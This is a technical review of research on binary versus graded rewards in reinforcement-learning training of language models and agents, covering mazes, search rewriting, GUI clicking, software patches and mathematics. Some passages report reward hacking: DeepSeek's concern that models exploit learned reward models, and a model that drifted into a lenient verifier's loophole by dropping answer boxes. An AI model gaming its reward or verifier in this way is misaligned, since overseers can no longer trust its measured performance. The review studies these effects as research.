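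All the dense rewards in this study estimated the chance of complete success. A program could instead count the correct nodes in a path before the first mistake, which would give different scores to many failed attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test this kind of reward, so their results don't rule out graded rewards in general.

### Edit distance and mathematical milestones

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested graded rewards that don't depend on complete success. In one task, a model had to reproduce a film quotation of 68 characters. The exact-match reward was 0 if the output did not contain the quotation. Otherwise it was 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra text. The graded reward was

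1 − D/n

where D is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer of the two. An output of the right length with 17 wrong characters scores 0.75. The reward moves in steps of 1/68 for outputs of this length, so it is graded but not continuous.

The other task was a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The goal was to find how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. The binary reward was 1 for this answer and 0 for any other.

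For the graded reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five milestones, such as a correct factorisation, which were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Solutions lost points for repeating steps or leaving out the final answer box. Clay and colleagues call this a process reward model, although it adds the milestone credit into one score for the whole rollout.

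| Task and model | Success before training | After exact-match or binary reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The graded reward made a large difference for Qwen3-1.7B and on the AIME problem. Exact match alone was enough for Qwen2-7B, after a plateau of about 40 steps. The starting success rate doesn't fully explain these differences, since the two models that started near 4% had very different results under the all-or-nothing rewards. At a success rate of 3.92%, about 27% of groups of eight would contain a success, so the binary reward did provide some signal on the AIME problem.

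Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and an edit-distance reward did not help it. This may be because edit distance provides little information about text unrelated to the quotation. A 680-character output can't score above 0.1 whatever it contains, and differences in score between such outputs come mostly from their length and chance matches.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. But their successful runs started with success rates of 0.3% or more, and every model that started at 0% stayed there under both rewards, including those they had deliberately trained to avoid the target. On the AIME problem, the average graded reward of one such model rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. The five milestones add up to 0.6, which is also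 the score for answering 118. The model had apparently collected nearly all the partial credit available, so the rewards within each group would have been almost uniform.

The AIME result is also a best case for graded rewards, because Clay and colleagues knew the answer, wrote milestones for this one problem, anticipated the most likely mistake, and tested the model on the same problem it had trained on.

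### Mazes, FlowFree and Sokoban

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model with 5 billion parameters to solve puzzles. The model receives a picture of a puzzle and generates an 81-frame video of its solution, which a program checks against the rules. The researchers first trained the model on videos of correct solutions, then used a version of GRPO with groups of 16.

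After the supervised training, the model solved 66.1% of mazes. A thousand steps with a binary reward raised this to 72.9%, about the same as the 72.2% for the researchers' full method, which used a graded reward. In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. The same number of steps with the binary reward raised success from 2.4% to 2.5%, while the graded reward raised it to 7.9%. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the graded reward raised success from 2.9% to 6.1%. Zhu and colleagues report that the binary reward gave little useful signal on Sokoban too, but they give no figures.

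The FlowFree reward gave 0.35 for keeping the original dots in place, 0.30 for connecting the squares of each colour, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for complete, valid paths. Five more rounds of supervised training left success rates at 2.5% on FlowFree and 2.7% on Sokoban, so the gain didn't come simply from more training on the same puzzles. Even with partial credit, the model failed more than nine in ten FlowFree puzzles.

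Zhu and colleagues attribute the binary reward's failure to groups without any successes. The average success rate alone wouldn't predict such a complete failure, because if every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about 32% of groups of 16 would contain at least one success. The model may have solved a few easy puzzles nearly every time and the rest almost never. In most groups for both kinds of puzzle, every attempt would get the same reward, so the average success rate can overstate how much a model can learn from a binary reward.

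### Search queries that all fail or all succeed

The same pattern is clearer in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, where Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions so that a fixed search system would find passages containing the answer. With a binary reward for finding such a passage, 18.34% of groups of eight attempts earned no reward.

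Only 6.5% of groups had any variation in their rewards. If both figures describe the same mix of questions, about 75% of groups must have been all successes, four times as many as earned nothing. If every question had a success probability of 0.8, only about 17% of groups would be all successes. The search's success must therefore have depended mostly on the question and very little on how the model rewrote it.

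Bansal and colleagues tested two graded rewards. The first, a retrieval reward, gave more credit for finding more passages with the answer and for ranking them higher, and reduced the credit if the rewrite dropped important words or was badly formed. The second combined the retrieval reward with a rubric. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether a rewrite keeps the question's meaning. A separate language model scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

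| Method | Groups with varied rewards | Answer in top 3 passages | Answer in top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | – | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Training on the binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Training on the retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Training on retrieval and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

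The retrieval reward produced varied scores in six times as many groups as the binary reward, but the model trained on it did no better than leaving the question unchanged. It may have learned to change the question very little, since the reward favours keeping the question's words. Adding the rubric increased the share of varied groups by only about 3 percentage points, yet the model trained with it improved on the original question. Two other language models, not used in training, also rated the final answers slightly higher (0.755 instead of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the search returned three passages). So what the rewards measured seems to have mattered more than how often they varied.

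The retrieval reward couldn't help in groups where every search failed, because it multiplies the search score by the other terms and so is 0 whenever no retrieved passage contains the answer. Nearly all the variation it added must have come from groups where at least one rewrite had already found a passage containing the answer.

The comparison with the binary reward is flawed because the training software replaced uniform groups with new ones only in the graded runs, which gave them a second advantage besides their reward. Bansal and colleagues turned this feature off for the binary run so that it wouldn't hide the lack of signal. The comparison between the two graded rewards doesn't have this problem, although it uses only one run of each.

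### When differences between failures are useful

These results fit together if a graded reward has to meet two conditions. The model's own failures must get different scores, and making the better-scoring failures more likely must also make success more likely. A small training step of size η along the gradient of the average graded reward r changes the success probability by approximately

η ∇E[r] · ∇p

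If all rollouts get the same score, ∇E[r] is zero. If the scores vary but the two gradients point in unrelated directions, their product is close to zero. If the gradients point in opposite directions, p falls. In the earlier 20-dial lock, the share of correct dials meets both conditions, because its gradient and the gradient of p both point towards the correct setting of every dial.

VinePPO's step credits did not meet the first condition on the hard star graphs. The credits from the stronger provers met it but apparently did not meet the second. FlowFree's partial credit met both well enough to produce a modest gain.

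A reward can also meet the second condition only for a while. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs in a small invented language based on the puzzle game Manufactoria. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a coloured tape only if it contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model failed every puzzle in this family, even with 128 attempts at each one.

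Sun and colleagues found that the model did not improve when trained on the binary reward alone. When they rewarded it for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. They then used the share of tests passed only as a warm-up before switching to the binary reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

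With 768 rollouts per training step, a success rate of 0.01% gives about one success every 13 steps, and a rate of 0.5% gives about four per step. Partial credit helped by getting the model to occasionally write a complete solution, but training on it any longer would probably have achieved little. The success rate then rose to nearly 100% under the binary reward, which is discontinuous. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a complete solution.

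Partial credit can also limit what a model learns once it sometimes succeeds. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two rewards for following instructions with two requirements. One gives 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gives 1 only when both are met. If the model is much more likely to meet one requirement than the other at the start of training, it can end up learning only the easier one with partial credit. In the paper's experiments, models trained with the binary reward could learn both, provided they sometimes met both at the start.

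### Easier tasks

Another way to get a first success is to change the tasks and keep the binary reward. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard star graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five branches of length five. Dr. GRPO then learned the hard version with no change to the algorithm. The stronger of their two provers was trained on this kind of mixture. The other was trained only on the smaller graphs and still had a 65% success rate on the hard ones.

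Adding easier graphs with two branches of length five, or with five branches of length two, did not help. The average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the graphs. Its written reasoning suggests that with two-branch graphs it learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, and that with branches of length two it could look up the answer directly and so never learned to backtrack. A mixture of all four types of graph worked, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to know in advance which easier tasks will help.

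In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a very simple transformer. The model is given two separate chains of n nodes each. It starts at a node on one chain and receives a binary reward for reaching the end of that chain. Before training, it tends to move forward but sometimes switches chains. When it starts far from the end, it finishes on the correct chain about half the time, but its early steps have almost no effect on the outcome.

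If every training example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. If a fixed share c of the examples starts close to the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε in a time proportional to n²/(cε²), and this carries over to the longer examples. The proof assumes exact gradients and a few technical conditions. When all the examples are long, the rewards vary widely but contain almost no information about which steps to take, as in the hidden-arrow example. Short examples provide that information because a single step can decide the outcome.

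Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations and tested it on systems of difficulty 15. Training only on that difficulty gave an accuracy of 52.9%. An even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though the model never trained on problems as hard as those in the test. Easier problems still helped substantially when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget, but training on very easy problems alone failed.

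The size of the gaps between difficulty levels also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that large gaps lead to long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, because a model that has mastered one level still finds the next too hard. If no suitable easier tasks exist, a developer can make the hard ones easier. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives guidance on a small number of problems that the model never solves, so that some attempts succeed and the attempts in a group no longer all receive the same reward.

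Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the partial-credit warm-up with easier puzzles, using the same Manufactoria tasks. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on an intermediate family, and finally on the target family. When the intermediate puzzles involved matching colour patterns, the model went on to master the target puzzles almost completely. When they involved treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers, it made little progress, although the two intermediate families were about equally difficult. What the model learns from easier tasks must therefore also help with the hard task, a condition much like the one for partial credit.

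Partial credit needs a verifier that can rank failures, and it can reward a model for stopping short of a full solution. Easier tasks avoid that risk because only complete solutions earn a reward, but someone has to find or create those tasks. A program can generate star graphs and equations at any difficulty, but a coding agent's developer may have no simpler version of a bug, while already having its hidden tests. Sun and colleagues consider the warm-up more widely useful because it needs no additional puzzles.

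## Experiments with language models that sometimes succeed

A model that already succeeds on some attempts can learn from a binary reward. A graded or step-level reward is then worth using only if the model learns more from it than from the binary reward for the same effort.

### Three reward levels instead of two

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model talks to a simulated shopper and edits orders in a database. A program then checks the database. The researchers compared a binary success reward with a graded reward equal to the share of required database changes the agent made correctly.

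For each random seed, the researchers collected one batch of 48 rollouts from Qwen3-14B, six for each of eight tasks. For each reward, they then trained a fresh copy of the model on that batch with a single policy update. Every copy learned from the same attempts, so luck in exploration could not favor one reward over another. The score in the table is the average share of required changes that the agent made correctly on 19 tasks it had not trained on.

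| Reward | Score after one update |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Binary | 0.484 |
| Graded | 0.563 |
| Graded, with only the levels 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.560 |
| Graded, credit only on turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Graded, credit on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

The three-level reward beat the binary reward by 0.076, which is 96% of the full graded reward's advantage. This counts against smoothness as the cause, because the three-level reward has two jumps and the binary reward has only one. If jumps held the binary reward back, adding another should not have helped. Even the full graded reward changes in jumps, one per database change.

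The middle level helps because it distinguishes a half-finished order from one the agent never started. Rewards varied within an average of 65% of groups with the binary reward (about five of the eight in a batch) and 90% with graded rewards (about seven).

The 96% figure is imprecise. The scores for individual seeds imply a 95% interval of roughly ±0.07 around the difference between the three-level and full graded rewards, which is almost as large as the gain, so more levels might still help somewhat. But the comparison that matters for the discontinuity explanation is between the three-level and binary rewards, and the three-level reward scored higher on all five seeds.

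It's less clear that the binary reward did any harm. The score fell on four of the five seeds, but it measures partial completion, which is what the graded reward trains. The rate of complete success was 36.7% for the untrained model, 40.3% with the graded reward and about 35.1% with the binary reward, so the drop with the binary reward was less than two points. Evaluation was also noisy. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated four of the trained models again on the same tasks, the scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. They reduced this problem by comparing models only within the same evaluation batch.

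A single update also can't show where training would end. Each copy would then collect its own rollouts, and a copy that starts badly might catch up. In longer runs by Singh and colleagues, training on a binary reward raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from about 22% to 42%.

The benefit also depended on the model. With an 8-billion-parameter version, the graded reward beat the binary one by 0.048, on all three seeds. With a 4-billion-parameter version, which completed the necessary series of tool calls in only 24% of its rollouts, the choice of reward made no difference.

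### Smooth rewards for clicking on a screen

Computer-use agents have to turn an instruction such as "open the settings" into a position on the screen. A position has an obvious distance from its target, unlike the text of a patch, so a smooth reward is a natural replacement for an indicator function in this task.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, did so with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision–language model that reads a screenshot and outputs a box around the element to click. The test counts an answer as correct if the centre of the predicted box falls inside the target. The usual binary reward applies the same rule. Their replacement adds two scores, and the first is

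exp(−½[(Δx/σₓ)² + (Δy/σ_y)²])

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two centres, and σₓ and σ_y are half the target's width and height. The second score measures the overlap between two bell-shaped distributions, one for each box, so it also depends on the predicted box's size and shape.

Suppose the target is a button 100 pixels wide and the predicted box is the right size but too far to one side. If the box is off by 40 pixels, it gets 1 under the binary reward, and 0.73 and 0.92 on the two smooth scores. At 60 pixels, the click misses and the binary reward is 0, but the smooth scores are still 0.49 and 0.84. At 300 pixels, the first smooth score is about 10⁻⁸, while the second, the overlap score, is 0.011. For distant misses, nearly all the information therefore comes from the overlap score, although Tang and colleagues describe their reward as informative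 at every distance.

They trained with GRPO in groups of eight and tested on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of mobile, desktop and web screens.

| Reward | Credit for misses? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, centre inside the target | No | 87.4% |
| Binary, boxes overlap by more than half | No | 85.8% |
| Smooth inside the target, 0 outside | No | 88.4% |
| Smooth everywhere, same width for all targets | Yes | 87.8% |
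| Smooth everywhere, centre score only | Yes | 92.1% |
| Smooth everywhere, overlap score only | Yes | 90.2% |
| Smooth everywhere, both scores | Yes | 93.3% |

The full reward beat the best binary reward by 5.9 points, but an equally smooth version with the same width for all targets gained only 0.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore depended on matching the width to the target. A width that suits a large panel is too lenient for a small icon, and one that suits the icon gives almost no reward for near misses on the panel. The earlier threshold example has the same trade-off.

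Tang and colleagues attribute the poor result of the inside-only reward to the discontinuity at the edge of the target. That reward also gives every miss a score of 0, so it can't rank misses, and this explains the result equally well. They didn't test a staircase reward with several levels outside the target, which would separate the two explanations because it would rank misses while keeping the jumps.

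The replacement also gives different rewards to different successes, since a click near the centre earns more than one near the edge. This could matter because success was already common. The paper lists the untrained model at 88.8% on the same benchmark, slightly above the 87.4% it reached after training on the binary reward. If every task had that 88.8% success rate, all eight attempts would succeed in 39% of groups of eight. But the inside-only reward also distinguishes between successes, and it gained just one point over the binary reward.

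Other studies of the same task have not found a consistent advantage for smooth rewards. *GuirlVG* (2025) compared four rewards after 500 training steps. Models that output a box reached 81.6% accuracy when the reward depended on the exact amount of overlap, and 79.9% with a binary reward that required an overlap of more than half. Models that output a single point and received a reward of 1 for landing inside the target reached 83.4%, the best of the four. The binary reward that matched the task therefore beat a continuous reward that measured something slightly different. In *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), the agent could zoom in before answering, and a reward that rose towards the target's centre but was zero outside the target led to marginally lower accuracy than a binary reward.

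*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) comes closest to the missing test of a reward that rises in steps. Its developers found a binary reward more stable than a continuous one based on distance, but the binary reward didn't distinguish narrow misses from wide ones, and about half of the errors were narrow misses. They settled on a reward with several discrete levels, inside and outside the target, which still ranked misses without being continuous.

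Later work has used both kinds of reward. *GUI-AC* (2026) reuses the bell-shaped scores for agents that must keep learning as interfaces change. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) keeps the binary reward and instead removes training tasks that the model solves in more than six of eight attempts.

The exact boundary of the success set may matter little. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared the usual binary reward for clicking inside the target box with one based on what the click did. The models trained on the two rewards scored within a quarter of a point of each other on every test set, averaged over three seeds.

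### Patch similarity and exact match

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) made a similar swap for software repair. Their model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received a bug report and the relevant files and wrote a patch without running any code. A patch in the wrong format earned −1. Any other patch earned a score from 0 to 1 for its textual similarity to the patch that the project's developers had accepted. In the comparison run, a correctly formatted patch earned 1 if it was identical to the developers' patch and 0 otherwise.

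The model learned the required format about equally well with both rewards, but it produced better repairs with the similarity reward. With exact match, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. The model could still learn the format from exact match because badly formatted patches received −1, so the rewards differed within a group that contained both badly and correctly formatted patches. Once every patch in a group has the right format and none is identical to the developers' patch, all the rewards in the group are the same.

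The comparison that Wei and colleagues describe as continuous versus discrete reward also changes how often the model earns any reward. There are usually many ways to fix a bug, but exact match accepts only one, down to the variable names. A reward for passing hidden tests is just as discontinuous, yet it would have accepted many more patches. When given the right files, the model trained on similarity could fix 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The experiment is therefore good evidence against exact match, but little evidence about the pass-all-tests reward. Wei and colleagues avoided running tests because of the cost and because many projects have no environment ready to run them in.

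Rewarding similarity also changes what the agent learns to do. A patch that copies the developers' text but reverses one comparison may score close to 1 and still fail. A correct repair written differently may score far lower, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage the model from exploring equivalent solutions.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) replaced textual similarity with a language model's judgement of whether two patches do the same thing, which led to better repairs. Textual similarity scores below 0.5 tended to be unreliable, whereas the language model's scores remained useful even for patches that looked very different from the reference. Both scores are graded, so the difference between them comes from what they measure.

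### Credit for individual turns

The graded rewards so far give a single score to the whole rollout, and ordinary GRPO applies the resulting advantage in full to every turn of the conversation. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving each turn a share of that advantage in proportion to the progress it made in the database.

This removed the whole benefit of the graded reward, as the score of 0.510 in the first table shows. In 98% of rollouts, all the measurable progress happened in the one turn when the agent wrote its changes to the database. A successful rollout typically needed five to eight tool calls in sequence. The agent first had to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, and these lookups received no credit because they didn't change the database.

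Giving the credit to random turns did about as badly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm came from concentrating the credit on too few turns and not from choosing the wrong ones. They tested this more thoroughly on BFCL V3, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, with a different model and 20 seeds. Keeping the total credit per rollout fixed, they compared several ways of distributing it:

| Turns that receive credit | Success rate compared with crediting all turns |
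|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 points |
| About three turns whose effects the checker can see | −1.7 points |
| Every tool call | +1.0 point (95% interval −0.7 to +2.7) |

Comparing database states doesn't show whether a lookup was useful, so step rewards based on that comparison miss much of the agent's work. In an artificial task where the researchers could control what share of the necessary steps the checker revealed, targeted credit beat uniform credit only when that share reached about 80%. They estimated the share at about 15% for the retail benchmark.

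### The cost of a step reward

A developer can also estimate the value of steps that leave no visible trace by crediting each step with the change in the model's success rate, as VinePPO did on the star graphs. Singh and colleagues tested this approach on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They cut each solution at five fixed positions and had the model write four extra endings from each cut. The resulting reward is called a Monte-Carlo reward because it relies on random samples.

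This method is meant to show which part of a solution mattered. It leaves the discontinuity in place, since the same binary verifier scores the extra endings and each estimated success rate is a multiple of one quarter.

The main comparison trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with and without the Monte-Carlo reward. Its result depends on what the two methods have in common:

| Both methods have the same | Monte-Carlo reward compared with ordinary GRPO |
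|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Number of generated tokens | −14.3 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |

The extra endings used 91% of all the tokens the model generated. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 50 updates with the Monte-Carlo reward and 584 with ordinary GRPO. Each Monte-Carlo update was slightly better, but not by enough to make up for having so few.

The gap is smaller when measured in training time because the extra endings take relatively little time. The model generates them in large batches and never trains on them. With the same number of tokens, a run with the Monte-Carlo reward took 0.14 hours on one graphics processor and an ordinary GRPO run took 0.43 hours. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the two after 0.14 hours, and ordinary GRPO was ahead on all 12 seeds.

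Generating one extra ending per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. The researchers also tried a learned critic, a simple regression on the model's internal state that predicts success without generating any text. At equal tokens, one form of the critic ended 0.4 points behind ordinary GRPO and the other ended 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic took time, however, so at equal training time the two forms were 1.2 and 0.7 points behind.

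In a further study, solutions could be twice as long, and every method trained for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use up its token budget. None of the four step-reward variants beat ordinary GRPO. The closest two trailed by 1.1 points, and one of these differences could have been due to chance.

These results come from small models with up to 4 billion parameters and from mathematics problems where a complete attempt takes little time. The balance may be different for an agent whose attempts take hours, although each extra ending would then take longer too. Singh and colleagues also adapted published methods to their own training setup, so better-tuned versions of those methods might perform better.

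### A gradient test that overestimated the benefit

Training runs are expensive, so researchers often check a new reward on a fixed batch of rollouts first. They calculate the update the reward would produce and compare it with a separate, careful estimate of the success rate's gradient.

The Monte-Carlo reward passed this test easily. Singh and colleagues examined what crediting individual steps adds to its update, which is the part that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce. This part had an average cosine of 0.84 with the corresponding part of the reference gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction. Shuffling the credits among the steps of each solution reduced the cosine to about zero.

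Training results didn't support this, even at an equal number of updates. In an earlier set of runs with a higher learning rate, adding the reward with a small weight made a difference of at most 3 points. With a large weight, accuracy ended 12.4 points below ordinary GRPO, even though the update's direction stayed closely aligned with the reference throughout the decline, with a cosine of at least 0.97. The policy also moved about 30 times as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as it did with the small weight.

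A second test takes noise and cost into account. If u is the update and h is the reference gradient, its efficiency is

(E[u · h])² / E[‖u‖²]

The numerator is larger when updates point in the right direction on average, and the denominator is larger when updates are large or erratic. The ratio is proportional to the largest improvement one small step could achieve. The Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO per update, but each of its updates used about 11 times as many tokens, so it was 0.145 times as efficient per token.

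The test correctly predicted that the Monte-Carlo reward would lose at equal tokens, and that versions with fewer extra endings would lose by less. But for all five rewards that Singh and colleagues checked, the predicted accuracies were too high, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. For the learned critic, the test implied average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points, while the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. An error of that size doesn't matter when a method is 14 points behind, but it is as large as the gains a developer would hope to find.

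The test describes one step from the initial policy, with the best possible step size. Training takes hundreds of steps at a preset learning rate, and the policy changes throughout.

### Training on problems near even odds

Instead of adding information to each rollout, a developer can choose problems with a success probability near one half, where uniform groups are rarest.

Before each update, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate problems and predicted the model's success rate on each from the model's internal state after it read the problem. They trained on the six problems with predicted success rates closest to one half, plus two chosen at random. The model did not have to generate any text for these predictions, but the runs took 9 to 14% longer to use the same number of tokens.

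With the same number of tokens, this method raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B over 54 seeds and by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B over 60 seeds. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing eight of the same 24 candidate problems at random brought no clear gain for either model, so the benefit came from which problems the method selected. Gains were similar on 1,543 test problems that none of the earlier studies had used. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems.

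The obvious explanation is that selection produces more groups with varied rewards. It did so in every setting, by 8 to 19 percentage points at the usual learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Changing the target success rate for Qwen3-0.6B makes the problem with this explanation clearer:

| Predicted success rate aimed for | Change in share of varied groups | Change in accuracy |
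|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About +11 points | +2.4 points |
| 0.85 | About +0.5 points | +2.4 points |
| 0.25 | +1.7 points | −0.6 points (not significant) |

The first two rows use the same 18 seeds and the last uses 24. Aiming for a success rate of 0.85 produced hardly any additional varied groups, yet it helped as much as aiming for 0.5. The candidate problems had an average predicted success rate of 0.42, so targets of 0.5 and 0.85 moved training towards easier problems, while a target of 0.25 moved it towards harder ones.

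From such results, Singh and colleagues concluded that selecting problems the model solves about half the time helps when the model fails most of the candidates, because selection then makes training easier. To test this, they recorded six further predictions in advance, and five held. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where they expected a gain and found no significant one. Four of the five correct predictions were of no gain, which was the more common outcome, so the strongest evidence comes from the tests that changed only the target.

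The gain from selection came mostly from faster learning. With selection, both models reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy using about 78% of the tokens. In runs with a stricter verifier, training Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long shrank selection's advantage from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO in the same setting also improved that model by 1.9 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling a constant learning rate lowered accuracy, but starting at twice the usual rate and decaying to zero brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of selection. Many comparisons of reward designs use a single learning rate, so some of the gains they report may also reflect a baseline that learns too slowly.

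Another common method, dynamic sampling, generates groups of attempts first and discards those in which every attempt gets the same reward. It reduced accuracy by 1.8 points on two Qwen3 models at an equal token budget, because the discarded groups counted towards that budget.

### A verifier that accepted too much

A binary reward can also change an agent's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. In most of the runs by Singh and colleagues, the verifier looked for the final answer inside a box, the standard format for these problems. If there was no box, it accepted the last number in the solution. That reward is still an indicator function, but of a larger set of solutions than the developers intended.

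Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 81.4% under the lenient rule and 0.4% under a strict rule that required a box. This drift was most common in long runs and at high learning rates. In the most affected study, the two measures differed by more than 10 percentage points in 49 of 408 evaluations of ordinary GRPO. When one method's models drifted less than another's, the choice of measure could make that method look better or worse by comparison.

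Singh and colleagues fixed the problem by correcting the verifier. When they retrained the affected configurations with the strict rule, they found no drift in 2,196 evaluations and no loss of accuracy.

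## Evidence from large training runs

Large training runs are expensive, so developers' reports seldom isolate the effect of the reward. The reports can still provide evidence against the discontinuity explanation if binary rewards work at scale or graded ones fail.

### DeepSeek's choice of rule-based rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning models R1-Zero and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later revised and published in *Nature*, describes their training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised training on worked solutions. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Fixed rules checked the answers to mathematics problems, and prepared test cases checked programs.

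The success rate of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, so its binary reward clearly didn't prevent learning. The model's initial ability helps explain why. If it had solved every training question 15.6% of the time, about 93% of its groups of 16 attempts would have included at least one success. DeepSeek also credits the mathematics and code in the base model's training data, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

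The reward wasn't the only influence on these results. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response, and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored final answers or intermediate steps. It had observed that during long training runs, the model being trained exploits flaws in the reward model (reward hacking). Retraining the reward model would also take considerable computation and complicate the training process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, DeepSeek abandoned process rewards, which score intermediate steps, early in the project partly because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it had already preferred rule-based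 rewards wherever possible because they resist manipulation.

These reasons concern the judge's accuracy and the resources it requires, not whether its scores are smooth. DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which no simple rule can check. But it added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

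R1 also received a graded reward for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. This is one of the few rewards in the report whose effect DeepSeek isolated. DeepSeek found that it slightly reduced performance, but kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

The report is less informative about software agents. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long.

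### Discarding groups with identical rewards

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the correctness reward binary and used dynamic sampling to deal with uniform groups. According to Verma, the algorithm replaces each uniform group with a group for another task until every group in the batch has mixed rewards.

This keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, but the model has to generate more text. With groups of 16 and a success probability of 0.1 on every task, the model generates about 1.2 groups for each one it keeps. At a success probability of 0.01 it generates about 7, at 0.0001 it generates about 625, and at zero it never fills the batch.

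Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model that reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. They added their changes one at a time, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42% to 50%. That gain may partly depend on the earlier changes, which included a higher limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability, a different way of averaging the loss over tokens, and different treatment of overlong answers. The gain also doesn't account for the computation used for discarded groups, which was enough to make the method counterproductive in Singh and colleagues' controlled comparisons. But the result shows that a developer can recover much of the lost signal without making the reward smoother.

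### A terminal agent that counts satisfied checks

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) switched to a graded reward because complete successes were too rare. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. In one kind of task, the agent must search hundreds of saved versions of a project for the change that introduced a bug, fix the bug and demonstrate the fix. A task can take more than 300 commands.

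Each task has a hidden verifier that reports several checks separately. If P is the number of checks that pass, the reward is

r = P / 20

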